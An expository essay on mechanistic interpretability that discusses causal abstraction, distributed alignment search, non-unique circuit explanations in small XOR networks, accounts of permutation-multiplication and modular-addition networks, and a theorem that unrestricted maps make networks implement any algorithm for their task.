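An obvious algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose we map the first unit to p and the second to q. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and keeps q = 1 from the base, so its output is "true". In the network, we copy 0.60 into the first unit and leave the second at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The mapping fails, although the network gets every ordinary input right.

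If we rotate the hidden activations back by 20° before the swap, the two coordinates are p and q. We replace the first coordinate, which turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotate forward again to get 0.60 and 1.28. The output is now 0.08, or "true", as predicted. The network represents p and q separately, but along axes rotated 20° from those of its units. Smolensky's code for two-bit strings likewise gave each digit its own direction across shared units.

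A translation is any invertible function from the values of one set of variables to the values of another. It loses no information, but it changes what counts as a single intervention. Suppose a variable holds a whole number and we want to fix its tens digit at 7 without changing the other digits. We can't do this by setting the variable to a constant. But if we translate the number into a list of digits, each with its own variable, we can set the tens-digit variable to 7.

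The interventions that a translation produces must behave like ordinary interventions. Interventions on different variables have to give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable has to override an earlier one. Setting a digit to a fixed value meets both requirements, but flipping a variable between 0 and 1 fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

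Geiger and colleagues combine the two ideas into a necessary condition for implementation. A network implements an algorithm only if we can translate the network's variables and then obtain the algorithm from the translated variables by constructive abstraction. This condition drops Chalmers's requirement of separate physical regions, since after a rotation two variables can share all their units. It also allows for Sprevak's radio signals, which share a space but differ in frequency.

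Much stranger translations than rotation also meet the condition. For example, a circuit could have a variable D₁ that is 1 if the first pair of inputs matches, a variable D₂ that works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and an output C that copies D₂. No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out by comparing D₁ with D₂. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. The function that replaces D₂ with "D₁ and D₂ are equal" is invertible, and it turns this circuit into the original one.

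We can read B₁ in the strange circuit directly from D₁, but setting it is harder. To hold B₁ at 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that depends only on A₃ and A₄. Many people would say that a circuit we have to rewire like this isn't running the original algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues are sympathetic to that view. The more freedom we allow a translation, the less it means to pass the test, and almost any network would pass if we set no limit.

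### Learning the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of rotated axes for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
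3. Replace the base vector's values on the chosen axes with the source's values, rotate the result back, and let the later layers finish the run.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts for the matching swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the disagreement.

The last three steps repeat over many pairs of inputs. Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights stay as they were. If h(b) and h(s) are the activation vectors for the base and the source, R is the rotation, and P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the vector after the swap is

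h′ = R⁻¹(R h(b) − P R h(b) + P R h(s))

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A score of 1 means they always match. In a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 0.5. The score depends only on outputs, so all the evidence for a variable inside the network comes from its effects on the output.

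*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method, because researchers first propose what algorithm the network uses and then look for where the algorithm's variables are in the network. A high score therefore supports the proposed algorithm but doesn't rule out untested ones.

### What the search found

For their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on the task with two pairs. Each object was a vector of random numbers, and the network made no errors even on objects it hadn't seen in training. They then tried three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair matches. The second computes this only for the first pair and does everything else in the final step. The third stores the first object and does all the comparing at the end.

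These are the best scores in the first hidden layer:

| What the algorithm works out or stores | Learned rotation | Nearest mapping to whole units | Search over groups of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Ordinary test questions couldn't have distinguished these algorithms, since all three give the same answers. The swaps rule out the third, at least in this layer and under any rotation that DAS could find. They don't distinguish the first two, which is expected because the second algorithm is the first with one variable left out, so a network that implements the first also implements the second.

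The rotation matters a great deal here, but the result doesn't quite show that no grouping of whole units would work. The search covered only groups of neighbouring units, and it must have missed better options, because the unit mapping nearest to the learned rotation scored 0.73 and the search's best was 0.60. In a layer of 16 units, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, ways to assign the units to the first pair, the second pair or neither. The scores also come from the examples that DAS used to learn the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts.

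A flexible search might find structure that isn't there, so the team also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The team takes these results as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That seems fair for the small networks, but the large ones show that a high score is weaker evidence of real structure when DAS has a very large hidden layer to search.

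### A perfect score for the wrong variable

DAS also gave a perfect score to a variable that turned out to be something else. The team tested BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "taxi" entails "car".

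In BERT's ninth layer, DAS found a rotation with a score of 1.00, while the nearest mapping to whole units scored 0.51. A second rotation then split the axes that DAS had assigned to the entailment variable almost perfectly, with a score of up to 0.98, into one part for the identity of the first word and another for that of the second. So this layer was apparently storing the two words, and later layers could work out how they were related. The first test couldn't detect this, because swapping both words always swaps their relation too.

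The same check on the equality network gave a different result. When the team searched for the first object's identity in the axes for "the first pair matches", the scores stayed at about 0.5. That network seems to keep the relation and discard the objects. A perfect score alone doesn't show whether a network stores a relation or the inputs needed to compute it, so this second check is worth making whenever a variable combines several inputs.

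### Larger language models

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a larger language model. With the original DAS, people have to find out by trial how many axes each variable needs. The extended version, Boundless DAS, also learns a mask, which gives each axis a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in. One question for this kind of analysis is whether a price lies between two numbers. An algorithm could answer it by checking each limit separately and then combining the results.

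Geiger and colleagues report that in 2025 Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to find such variables, and that these helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, like the price question with amounts in Turkish lira.

These studies rest on the assumption that a linear map will find the variable if a language model has it, which is not true of some small networks. Networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol's identity and whose size encodes its position in the sequence. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along one line, so no rotation puts them on separate axes. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but most researchers have searched with linear tools, so this is weak evidence that there are none.

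### When is a mapped state a representation?

So far, τ has only matched activations with the values of B₁ and B₂. Saying that some units represent "these two objects are the same" is a further claim. Geiger and colleagues use Harding's three criteria for representation. A state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

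The second pair of units in the small network meets all three conditions. Its activations are equal exactly when x₃ and x₄ are equal, so it carries the information. Changing the pair can change the network's answer, so the later layers use that information. The pair can also be wrong. If the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and we set the pair to (1, 0), the network treats x₃ and x₄ as different and answers no when it should answer yes. The row of lights on the adder's case, by contrast, would carry information that the adder doesn't use.

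This account assumes an interpretation of the inputs and output, and the states in between get their content from their causal role. Shagrir does roughly the opposite, using content to decide which computation to attribute to a device. Geiger and colleagues can avoid circularity for a network's intermediate states, but they still need another explanation of how the inputs and output get their content.

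After a rotation, it is less clear what does the representing, since it is no longer a unit or a set of units. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that it could be a set of points in the space of possible activations. That fits the equality network. In the strange circuit with D₁ and D₂, Geiger and colleagues think we would have to identify the representation with the operation on the circuit that puts it into the state of representing the property.

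Some philosophers doubt that evidence of this kind shows that a state is a representation. *Intro to the Symposium* (Sprevak and Fallon, 2026) summarises an argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey about neuroscience. They think that we can often explain just as much by calling a neural state a "causal mediator", something that passes an effect along, and that whether we call it a representation should depend on how later computations use it. The small network could meet this higher standard, because we can see the next layer comparing a with b. A DAS score alone probably couldn't, because it measures the effect on the output without describing the steps that lead there. In the same collection, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs from the one in cognitive science over content, use and misrepresentation. If so, criteria that suit one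 field may not suit the other.

Error is the hardest problem for a state mapping. In the example above, somebody had to interfere to make the units wrong, but we also want to say that networks make mistakes on their own. Suppose we give the small network (0.001, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes. But a is 0.001 and b is 1, which gives y = 0.999 − 0.991 = 0.008, so the network answers no. The later layers respond as though the first two inputs matched, and it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented them as the same.

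The network made no mistake under a rival description. Its output formula implies that it treats two inputs as matching whenever their difference is less than 1/199 of the difference between the other two. An algorithm with that rule predicts every answer the network gives, including this one. So if we always choose the mapping that fits best, nothing the network does with an ordinary input will count as an error.

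We can count an answer as an error only if we prefer an algorithm that fits the network slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons to do so: the larger system might tend to correct the odd answer, or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the network will do next. Nobody is training our network any further, so only the second reason applies, and it depends on which inputs we expect. If they are all 0s and 1s, the two algorithms make the same predictions and the simpler one is easier to use. If small differences are common, the rule about 1/199 will predict the network's answers better.

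## Do experiments on small networks single out one circuit and one algorithm?

The equality network passed the tests for two algorithms, but one was only a simpler version of the other. It would be more troubling if a network passed the tests for two quite different algorithms. To check for this, we would have to try every candidate algorithm on every part of a network, which is practical only if the network is tiny.

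In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues at the Université Grenoble Alpes trained very small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They then tested whether only one explanation of each network meets the criteria that interpretability researchers normally use. In their sense, an explanation consists of the algorithm the network runs, written as a set of logic gates, and the location of each gate in the network.

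### Trying every candidate

Some researchers start with the "where". They remove parts of the network, keep any circuit that still reproduces its behaviour, and then work out which logic gates the remaining units compute. Others start with the "what", as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies with existing criteria:

| Strategy | Candidate | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
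| Where, then what | A circuit | Circuit error: how closely the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour |
| Where, then what | A reading of the circuit as logic gates | Mapping consistency: whether the activations always match the values of the gates |
| What, then where | An algorithm together with its location | Interchange intervention accuracy: how often swaps have the predicted effect |

The researchers listed every candidate, so their results didn't depend on a search method that might have stopped at the first good answer. Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits in the same network had no error, individual circuits had several consistent interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the interchange intervention tests perfectly.

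### An XOR network with two algorithms

We can see how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and four hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄, and the network answers 1 if y is above 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
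| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we start with the "where" and remove units by setting them to zero. Of the sixteen sets of units we could keep, six still compute XOR without error. Four of these contain a unit we could also remove without causing errors. The other two are the pair h₁ and h₂ and the pair h₃ and h₄, which share no units.

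The two pairs suggest different algorithms. In the first pair, one unit detects that only x₁ is 1, the other detects that only x₂ is 1, and the output is 1 if either is active. In the second pair, h₃ is positive when at least one input is 1, h₄ is positive when both are, and the output is 1 when h₃ is positive but h₄ is not.

Each pair also has more than one reading. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on both h₁ and h₂, so that zero activation counts as 1, the output becomes a NAND gate instead of an OR gate. We can choose the labels separately for each hidden unit, so a circuit with ten hidden units has 1,024 labellings. The number of readings grows very quickly if each labelling is counted, but most people wouldn't consider these readings to be different algorithms.

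If we only require the mapping to be consistent on ordinary inputs, we can also read the second pair in a stranger way. The unit h₃ has three levels, like Shagrir's devices, and equals 1 exactly when the inputs differ, so we could say that h₃ has already computed XOR and the output only copies its answer. This reading agrees with every row of the table, but it fails an interchange intervention. If we copy h₃ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the reading predicts that the answer stays 0, but y becomes 2 and the answer is 1.

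Interchange interventions don't always leave one algorithm standing, though. Now we keep all four units and start with the "what". Here are two algorithms and their locations:

| Algorithm | First variable | Second variable | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One but not both | "At least one input is 1", in h₁, h₂ and h₃ | "Both inputs are 1", in h₄ | 1 if the first variable is 1 and the second is 0 |
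| Two detectors | "The inputs differ", in h₁ and h₂ | "The inputs differ", in h₃ and h₄ | 1 if either variable is 1 |

Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and the source input is (0, 1). For the first algorithm, we copy h₄ from the source run, which sets it to 0. The algorithm predicts the answer 1, and the network's answer is also 1, because y is now 2. For the second algorithm, we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run. This algorithm also predicts 1, and the network's answer is again 1, because y is 1.

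Both algorithms pass for all sixteen choices of base and source. In the first, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ equals 2 whenever at least one input is 1, and h₄ cancels the 2 when both are. In the second, each pair of units adds 1 to the output when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

The two algorithms never make conflicting predictions about the same swap, because they divide the units differently and therefore cover different swaps. The choice between them is therefore truly underdetermined. Chalmers would say that the network implements both algorithms, and both are true summaries of the four activations. But the network has worked out the answer before the last step according to only one of them.

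### What makes the number of explanations grow

Such cases also occur in networks with more realistic training. Méloux and colleagues varied network size, training length and noise, and also trained networks on several tasks at once, and the problem persisted in all of these conditions. The later paper *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of valid explanations Méloux and colleagues found rose dramatically with network size.

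Some of that growth may be trivial. If we added a fifth unit to our XOR network and it had no effect on the output, the number of circuits that compute XOR would rise from six to twelve, since each of the six could include the new unit or leave it out. A rise from two minimal circuits to four would be more interesting, because each would be a different way to do the task.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study, examines which conditions produce equivalent circuits, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods for making a network's connections fewer or less overlapping correlated only weakly with uniqueness. This is disappointing, because a penalty on large weights should discourage a network from learning more than one circuit for the same task.

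Task complexity strongly predicted whether a network had more than one such circuit. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. Both can happen because circuits that count as different can share the same pathway. In our example, the circuit with h₁, h₂ and h₄ computes XOR in the same way as the circuit with only h₁ and h₂. If many of the extra circuits are like this, a researcher might get a reasonably definite answer about the pathway even when the exact circuit isn't identifiable.

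### Testing the circuits on other inputs

The two pairs in our network agree on all four ordinary inputs, but we could try to separate them by using inputs other than 0 and 1. Small amounts of noise don't help. As long as neither input moves by 0.25 or more, both pairs and the full network give the same answers. Inputs further away do make a difference:

| Input | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ | Full network |
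|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | y = 0, answer 0 | y = 1, answer 1 | y = 1, answer 1 |
| 2, 0 | y = 2, answer 1 | y = 0, answer 0 | y = 2, answer 1 |

The second pair matches the full network on one input, and the first pair matches it on the other. So which circuit looks better depends on which unusual inputs we choose, and XOR has no defined output for (0.5, 0.5).

The same difficulty arises in networks trained to compute XOR. In a network with two hidden layers of two units each, several subcircuits gave the correct output for all four inputs. When the training data included noise, testing the two best subcircuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range did not clearly separate them. When the training data had no noise, one subcircuit performed better on noisy inputs and another performed better on inputs far outside the usual range.

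Interventions narrowed the choice further. One of the two best subcircuits matched the full network slightly more closely when the experimenters changed units that the subcircuit and the network shared. The same subcircuit also did best when they exchanged whole subcircuits between runs and checked whether the rest of the network could produce the answer alone. These tests settled only which units to keep, because several ways of connecting those units still had identical scores.

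The last kind of test, which rejects any circuit whose work the rest of the network can also do, would leave us with a larger and less readable circuit in our own network. On the input (1, 0), we can set h₁ and h₂ to zero and the answer will still be 1, because h₃ and h₄ supply it. The same is true if we set h₃ and h₄ to zero instead, so the test would reject both pairs.

### Language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds the same ambiguity in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so it is not limited to networks with four hidden units trained on simple tasks. When the inputs changed in controlled ways, the method for finding circuits returned different ones, but they were interchangeable. The method had been picking different members of one large set of equally good circuits. The paper calls this "phantom specialization", because the model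 only appears to have a specialised circuit for each kind of input.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches language models for circuits that perform well but share as little structure as possible, and finds them on many standard benchmarks. The effect gets stronger as the search collects more circuits. In one case, three connections were enough for an explanation, yet none of them was indispensable. The paper suggests this happens because networks use superposition, in which many features share the same units as overlapping directions.

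These results concern circuits, so they match only the first stage of the Grenoble search. They make it less likely that the ambiguity is limited to toy networks, but they don't show that several algorithms fit a language model perfectly, and nobody can list every candidate in a model of that size.

### Do we need a unique explanation?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could respond by making the criteria stricter or combining several of them. They also say that uniqueness might not be achievable without additional constraints, since researchers in some sciences accept more than one valid theory.

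They also suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, whereas someone who wants to understand it does. This is right about prediction, because two explanations that both fit will usually predict the same outputs. It seems too optimistic about control, because knowing one circuit that can produce a behaviour isn't enough to remove that behaviour. Suppose an engineer finds h₁ and h₂, takes them to be the XOR circuit, and deletes them to stop the network from computing XOR. The network will still give all four correct answers.

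### Three accounts of multiplying permutations

Researchers can also disagree about a network because some have overlooked something. A well-documented case began in 2023 with networks that learned to combine permutations.

A permutation is a way to rearrange some objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives a permutation, called the product of the two. The networks have a single hidden layer, take two permutations as input and must output their product. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can check every answer.

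Chughtai and colleagues proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that the product of two matrices is the matrix of the combined permutation. On their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and uses the result to find the answer. They hoped the same algorithm would cover many kinds of groups (sets with a multiplication rule like that of permutations), including the numbers under modular addition.

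Their own results already gave some reason to doubt this account. In four networks that had learned addition modulo 113, it explained between 95% and 98% of the variation in the outputs. In one network for permutations of five objects, it explained over 99.9% of the variation in the input weights but only 59% of the variation in the outputs. So the input weights clearly contained the matrices, but the network was apparently using them differently from how the account describes.

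In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup and came to a different conclusion. They plotted the units' values before the ReLU and noticed that almost every unit took only a few distinct ones. Each value corresponded to a coset, one of the equal-sized classes into which a subgroup divides the permutations. For example, sorting the 120 permutations by where they move the fifth object gives five classes of 24.

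A unit can use such classes to detect, for example, whether the fifth object ends up in first place. The first permutation moves the object to some place k, and the second moves the contents of some place m to first place. The object ends up in first place exactly when k and m are equal. For the first permutation, the network assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. For the second, it assigns the same values with the opposite sign. If k and m are both 2, the unit receives 2 − 2 = 0. If k is 2 and m is 4, it receives 2 + 2 = 4.

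A ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a zero from one unit is ambiguous. A second unit with all the signs reversed removes the ambiguity, because both activations are zero only if the places match. The small equality network compared its inputs in the same way. The 25 combinations of an object and a final place together identify every permutation. The output layer then has to select the permutation that no unit's activation rules out.

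Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments but still found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple. Two teams with full access to the same kind of network had described it in incompatible ways.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices act only on a small set of vectors that the network has learned, and they always swap these vectors with one another. For permutations of four objects, the vectors can be the four corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

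Write ρ(x) for the matrix of the permutation x, let b and b′ be two vectors from the learned set, and let a be another fixed vector. For the inputs x and y, a hidden unit then has the activation

ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

Moving the matrix in the first term to the other side turns b · ρ(x)a into a · ρ(x)⁻¹b. Since ρ(x)⁻¹b is always one of the five vectors, this term can take at most five values, however many permutations there are. The permutations that lead to the same vector form a coset, and they all give the same value. The second term works the same way. The two terms cancel when ρ(x)⁻¹b and ρ(y)b′ are equal, which means the product of x and y takes b′ to b.

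The matrices in the first account thus explain why the units take the discrete values described in the second. The cosets and the representations each describe part of the same mechanism, so they were never alternatives. But the claim that the network works by composing matrices in general turned out to be wrong.

### Judging an explanation by a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a proof about the network's accuracy. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an interpretation and returns a lower bound on the accuracy. The bound must hold even if the interpretation is false, so a bad interpretation can only weaken it.

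It is easy to write such a program without understanding the network. A program that always returns 0% is never wrong, and one that tries all 14,400 questions gives the exact accuracy. An interpretation proves its worth if it gives a high guarantee in less time than trying everything. The program does this in stages:

1. It uses the interpretation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates by how much the correct answer beats every other answer in the idealised version.
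3. It puts a limit on how far the outputs of the real network can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the questions on which the correct answer wins by enough to survive that difference.

Symmetry removes most of the computation in the second stage. In the idealised network, the score of an answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the same for the correct answer to every question. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 questions, so the program has to calculate it only once.

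For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every question, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

This is better evidence than a high score on a few interventions, because the proof covers every input and must account for anything the interpretation leaves out. But the team that wrote the proofs for the rival accounts also had its own account, and someone else might have found better proofs for the rivals. More than half of the networks didn't reach the 95% guarantee, either because the interpretation is incomplete for them or because the estimates in the proof were too loose. A proof also can't settle a choice between labels, since swapping them leaves the network and the calculation unchanged.

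The dispute still looks quite different from the XOR example, because it arose from partial descriptions and one overextended claim rather than from underdetermination. The weights contained all the information needed to improve on the first two accounts, and closer study led to a description that explained why each had seemed right.

### Clocks, pizzas and approximate cosets

The clock and the pizza, the two methods for modular addition from the first section, don't fit the same networks equally well either. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), both methods place a number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is the number of times the numbers go round. The clock adds angles, which requires something like multiplication, whereas the pizza only has to add two vectors.

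Adding vectors can lose the information needed to distinguish two sums. Let n be 12 and f be 1, as on a clock face. The numbers 0 and 6 lie opposite each other, so their vectors add up to zero, and so do those of 1 and 7. A pizza therefore has the same intermediate vector for both sums, although the answers are 6 and 8. A second pizza with f = 2 can distinguish them, because 0 and 6 then share a point on the circle, as do 1 and 7. A clock does not have this problem, however far apart the two numbers are.

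Zhong and colleagues, who first described the pizza, measured this with distance irrelevance, which shows whether the outputs depend on how far apart the two inputs are. They also tested whether the outputs respond in the same way to small changes in either input's vector, as they should if the network only adds the two. Anyone with the weights can therefore detect when a pizza has been mistaken for a clock.

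McCracken and colleagues accept these differences but claim that they are differences of detail. The common algorithm they propose is a looser version of the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For instance, among the whole numbers from 0 to 90, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the two remainders together identify it.

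This doesn't work directly if n is a prime number such as 11, which has no smaller factors except 1. But a unit can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on its own circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A unit with frequency 1 is positive for the answers 9, 10, 0, 1 and 2. A unit with frequency 3 is positive for 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8, because multiplying these by 3 gives numbers close to 0 modulo 11. The only answer for which both units are positive is 0.

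Combining frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and its rivals. If each unit gives an answer k steps from the correct one the score cos(2πfk/11), the unit with frequency 1 gives the correct answer 1 and its nearest rivals 0.84. With both units, the correct answer gets 2 and the best rival gets 0.70. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies that training produced in clocks, pizzas and plainer networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

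An account this general could fit many networks just because it is vague. The logarithmic growth eases that worry, because it is a specific prediction that could have failed. Some networks don't follow it. In plain networks with one hidden layer, whose inputs aren't first turned into learned vectors, the units together use about n/2 frequencies, as earlier researchers had found. Adding a layer or learned input vectors sharply reduces that number.

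Which description is more useful depends on the question. Predicting which sums are likely to be hard for a network requires distinguishing clocks from pizzas, but the common account can be used to predict what to expect in a deeper network or for a larger n. Zhong and colleagues showed that training can produce both kinds of circuit in a single network, so even the finer description may not single out one circuit for the whole network.

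## If any mapping is allowed, does every network implement every algorithm?

So far, researchers have mapped an algorithm's variables either to whole units or to directions found by rotating a layer's activations. But causal abstraction allows the mapping to be any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow every such function, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

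The words "for that task" limit the claim to algorithms for the task the network performs. A chess network doesn't implement an algorithm for addition, because the mapping has to leave the inputs and the output as they are, though the steps in between can be anything.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that every layer has an invertible map under which all interchange interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts, as long as five conditions hold:

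- The network solves the task.
- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

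Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet the condition about information when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. But a ReLU can make a network fail this condition. For example, the hand-built equality network has the same activations in its first hidden layer whether its first two inputs are both 0 or both 1. No map could recover the first input's value from those activations, so the theorem doesn't cover that network.

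### The proof on four inputs

The AND network with the 20° rotation is small enough to show how the proof works. It has two hidden units and answers "true" when their sum is above 1.8. Here is an odd algorithm for AND. It works out whether the inputs p and q differ, stores the result as Z (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), and answers "true" if p is 1 and Z is 0. We can make the network implement it as follows:

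1. Number the inputs, so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. Let the map send the hidden activations for input n to the point (n, n).
2. Use the first coordinate for Z. If it is 1 or 4, the inputs match and Z is 0. If it is 2 or 3, they differ and Z is 1. The second coordinate is spare.
3. Now copy Z from a run on input 1 into a run on input 3. This gives the point (1, 3). No ordinary input leads to this point, so we can still choose which activations it stands for.
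4. The algorithm takes Z = 0 from the source and p = 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". We therefore let (1, 3) stand for the activations (2, 2), which add up to 4 and make the network answer "true".
5. Choose different activations in the same way for the other eleven mixed points, and extend the map to the rest of the plane so that it stays invertible.

Every swap now has the effect the algorithm predicts. We can't run out of activations, because vectors close enough to (2, 2) also lead to "true". In a deeper network, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

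No linear map could do this. On the input (1, 0), the network's sum is 0.52 too low for "true". Copying Z from either (0, 0) or (1, 1) has to raise the sum by more than that. Under a linear map, copying Z from (0, 1) would raise the sum by the total of those two increases, because (0, 1) equals (0, 0) + (1, 1) − (1, 0). The network would then answer "true" when the algorithm predicts "false".

### Why counterfactuals don't stop it

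Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments, though Sutter and colleagues don't discuss that debate. Chalmers answered Putnam by arguing that a physical system implements a computation only if it would also make the right transitions in counterfactual cases, including from states that never occur.

The AND network gets them right. Setting its hidden units to (2, 2) reliably causes it to answer "true". We chose which physical change counts as "setting Z to 0", whereas Putnam chose which states to group together.

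Chalmers limited this kind of choice by giving each component its own physical region. An unrestricted translation removes that limit, because it lets us decide separately what each combination of coordinates stands for. Restoring the limit would also rule out the 20° rotation, which revealed something real about the network.

The theorem is closest to Putnam's claim that a system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. To make that claim work for a simple machine, Chalmers had to add a part that recorded its inputs. A network whose layers lose no information already has such a record in its activations.

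Chalmers also thought that a false implementation with many components would need records too large to fit in the universe. The theorem avoids this by treating activations as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. But a 16-bit activation in an actual network has at most 65,536 possible values, so one coordinate couldn't hold a different value for every sentence that a language model might read. A map could spread the record over many units, but the proof as it stands is about an idealised network.

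We also had to run the algorithm ourselves to decide what (1, 3) should stand for. Aaronson's objection to the chess-playing waterfall applies here too, because the map computes the answer from p and Z, and the network only supplies activations that lead to "true" or "false".

### Can anyone find these maps?

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the distributed alignment search (DAS) experiments with three classes of map. The simplest used whole units, which a search added one at a time. The next used rotations, as in the original method. The most flexible used a reversible network, in which each step adds a function of one half of a vector to the other half. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the map is invertible however many steps it has.

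For one task, the equality task with two pairs of objects, they trained networks with 16 units per hidden layer. With rotations, the scores for the two algorithms that compare objects within a pair dropped substantially in the third layer, much as in the original study. A researcher might conclude from this drop that the comparison is easier to find early in the network. With the flexible maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they no longer gave evidence about location.

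The other task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. These are the scores with flexible maps:

| Network | Does it solve the task? | Interchange intervention accuracy |
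|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained | Yes | Near-perfect in every layer |
| Equality network, untrained | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia 410M, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than before training |
| Pythia, all sizes, untrained | No | 100% |

The equality networks' scores are for algorithms that compare the objects in a pair, and guessing would score about 50%. In the original study, DAS with rotations did no better than guessing on small untrained networks.

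The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained networks. Applying a map and then its inverse, with no swap in between, leaves the activations unchanged, so an untrained network still fails on ordinary inputs. If it answers correctly only after a swap, the answer must come from the map.

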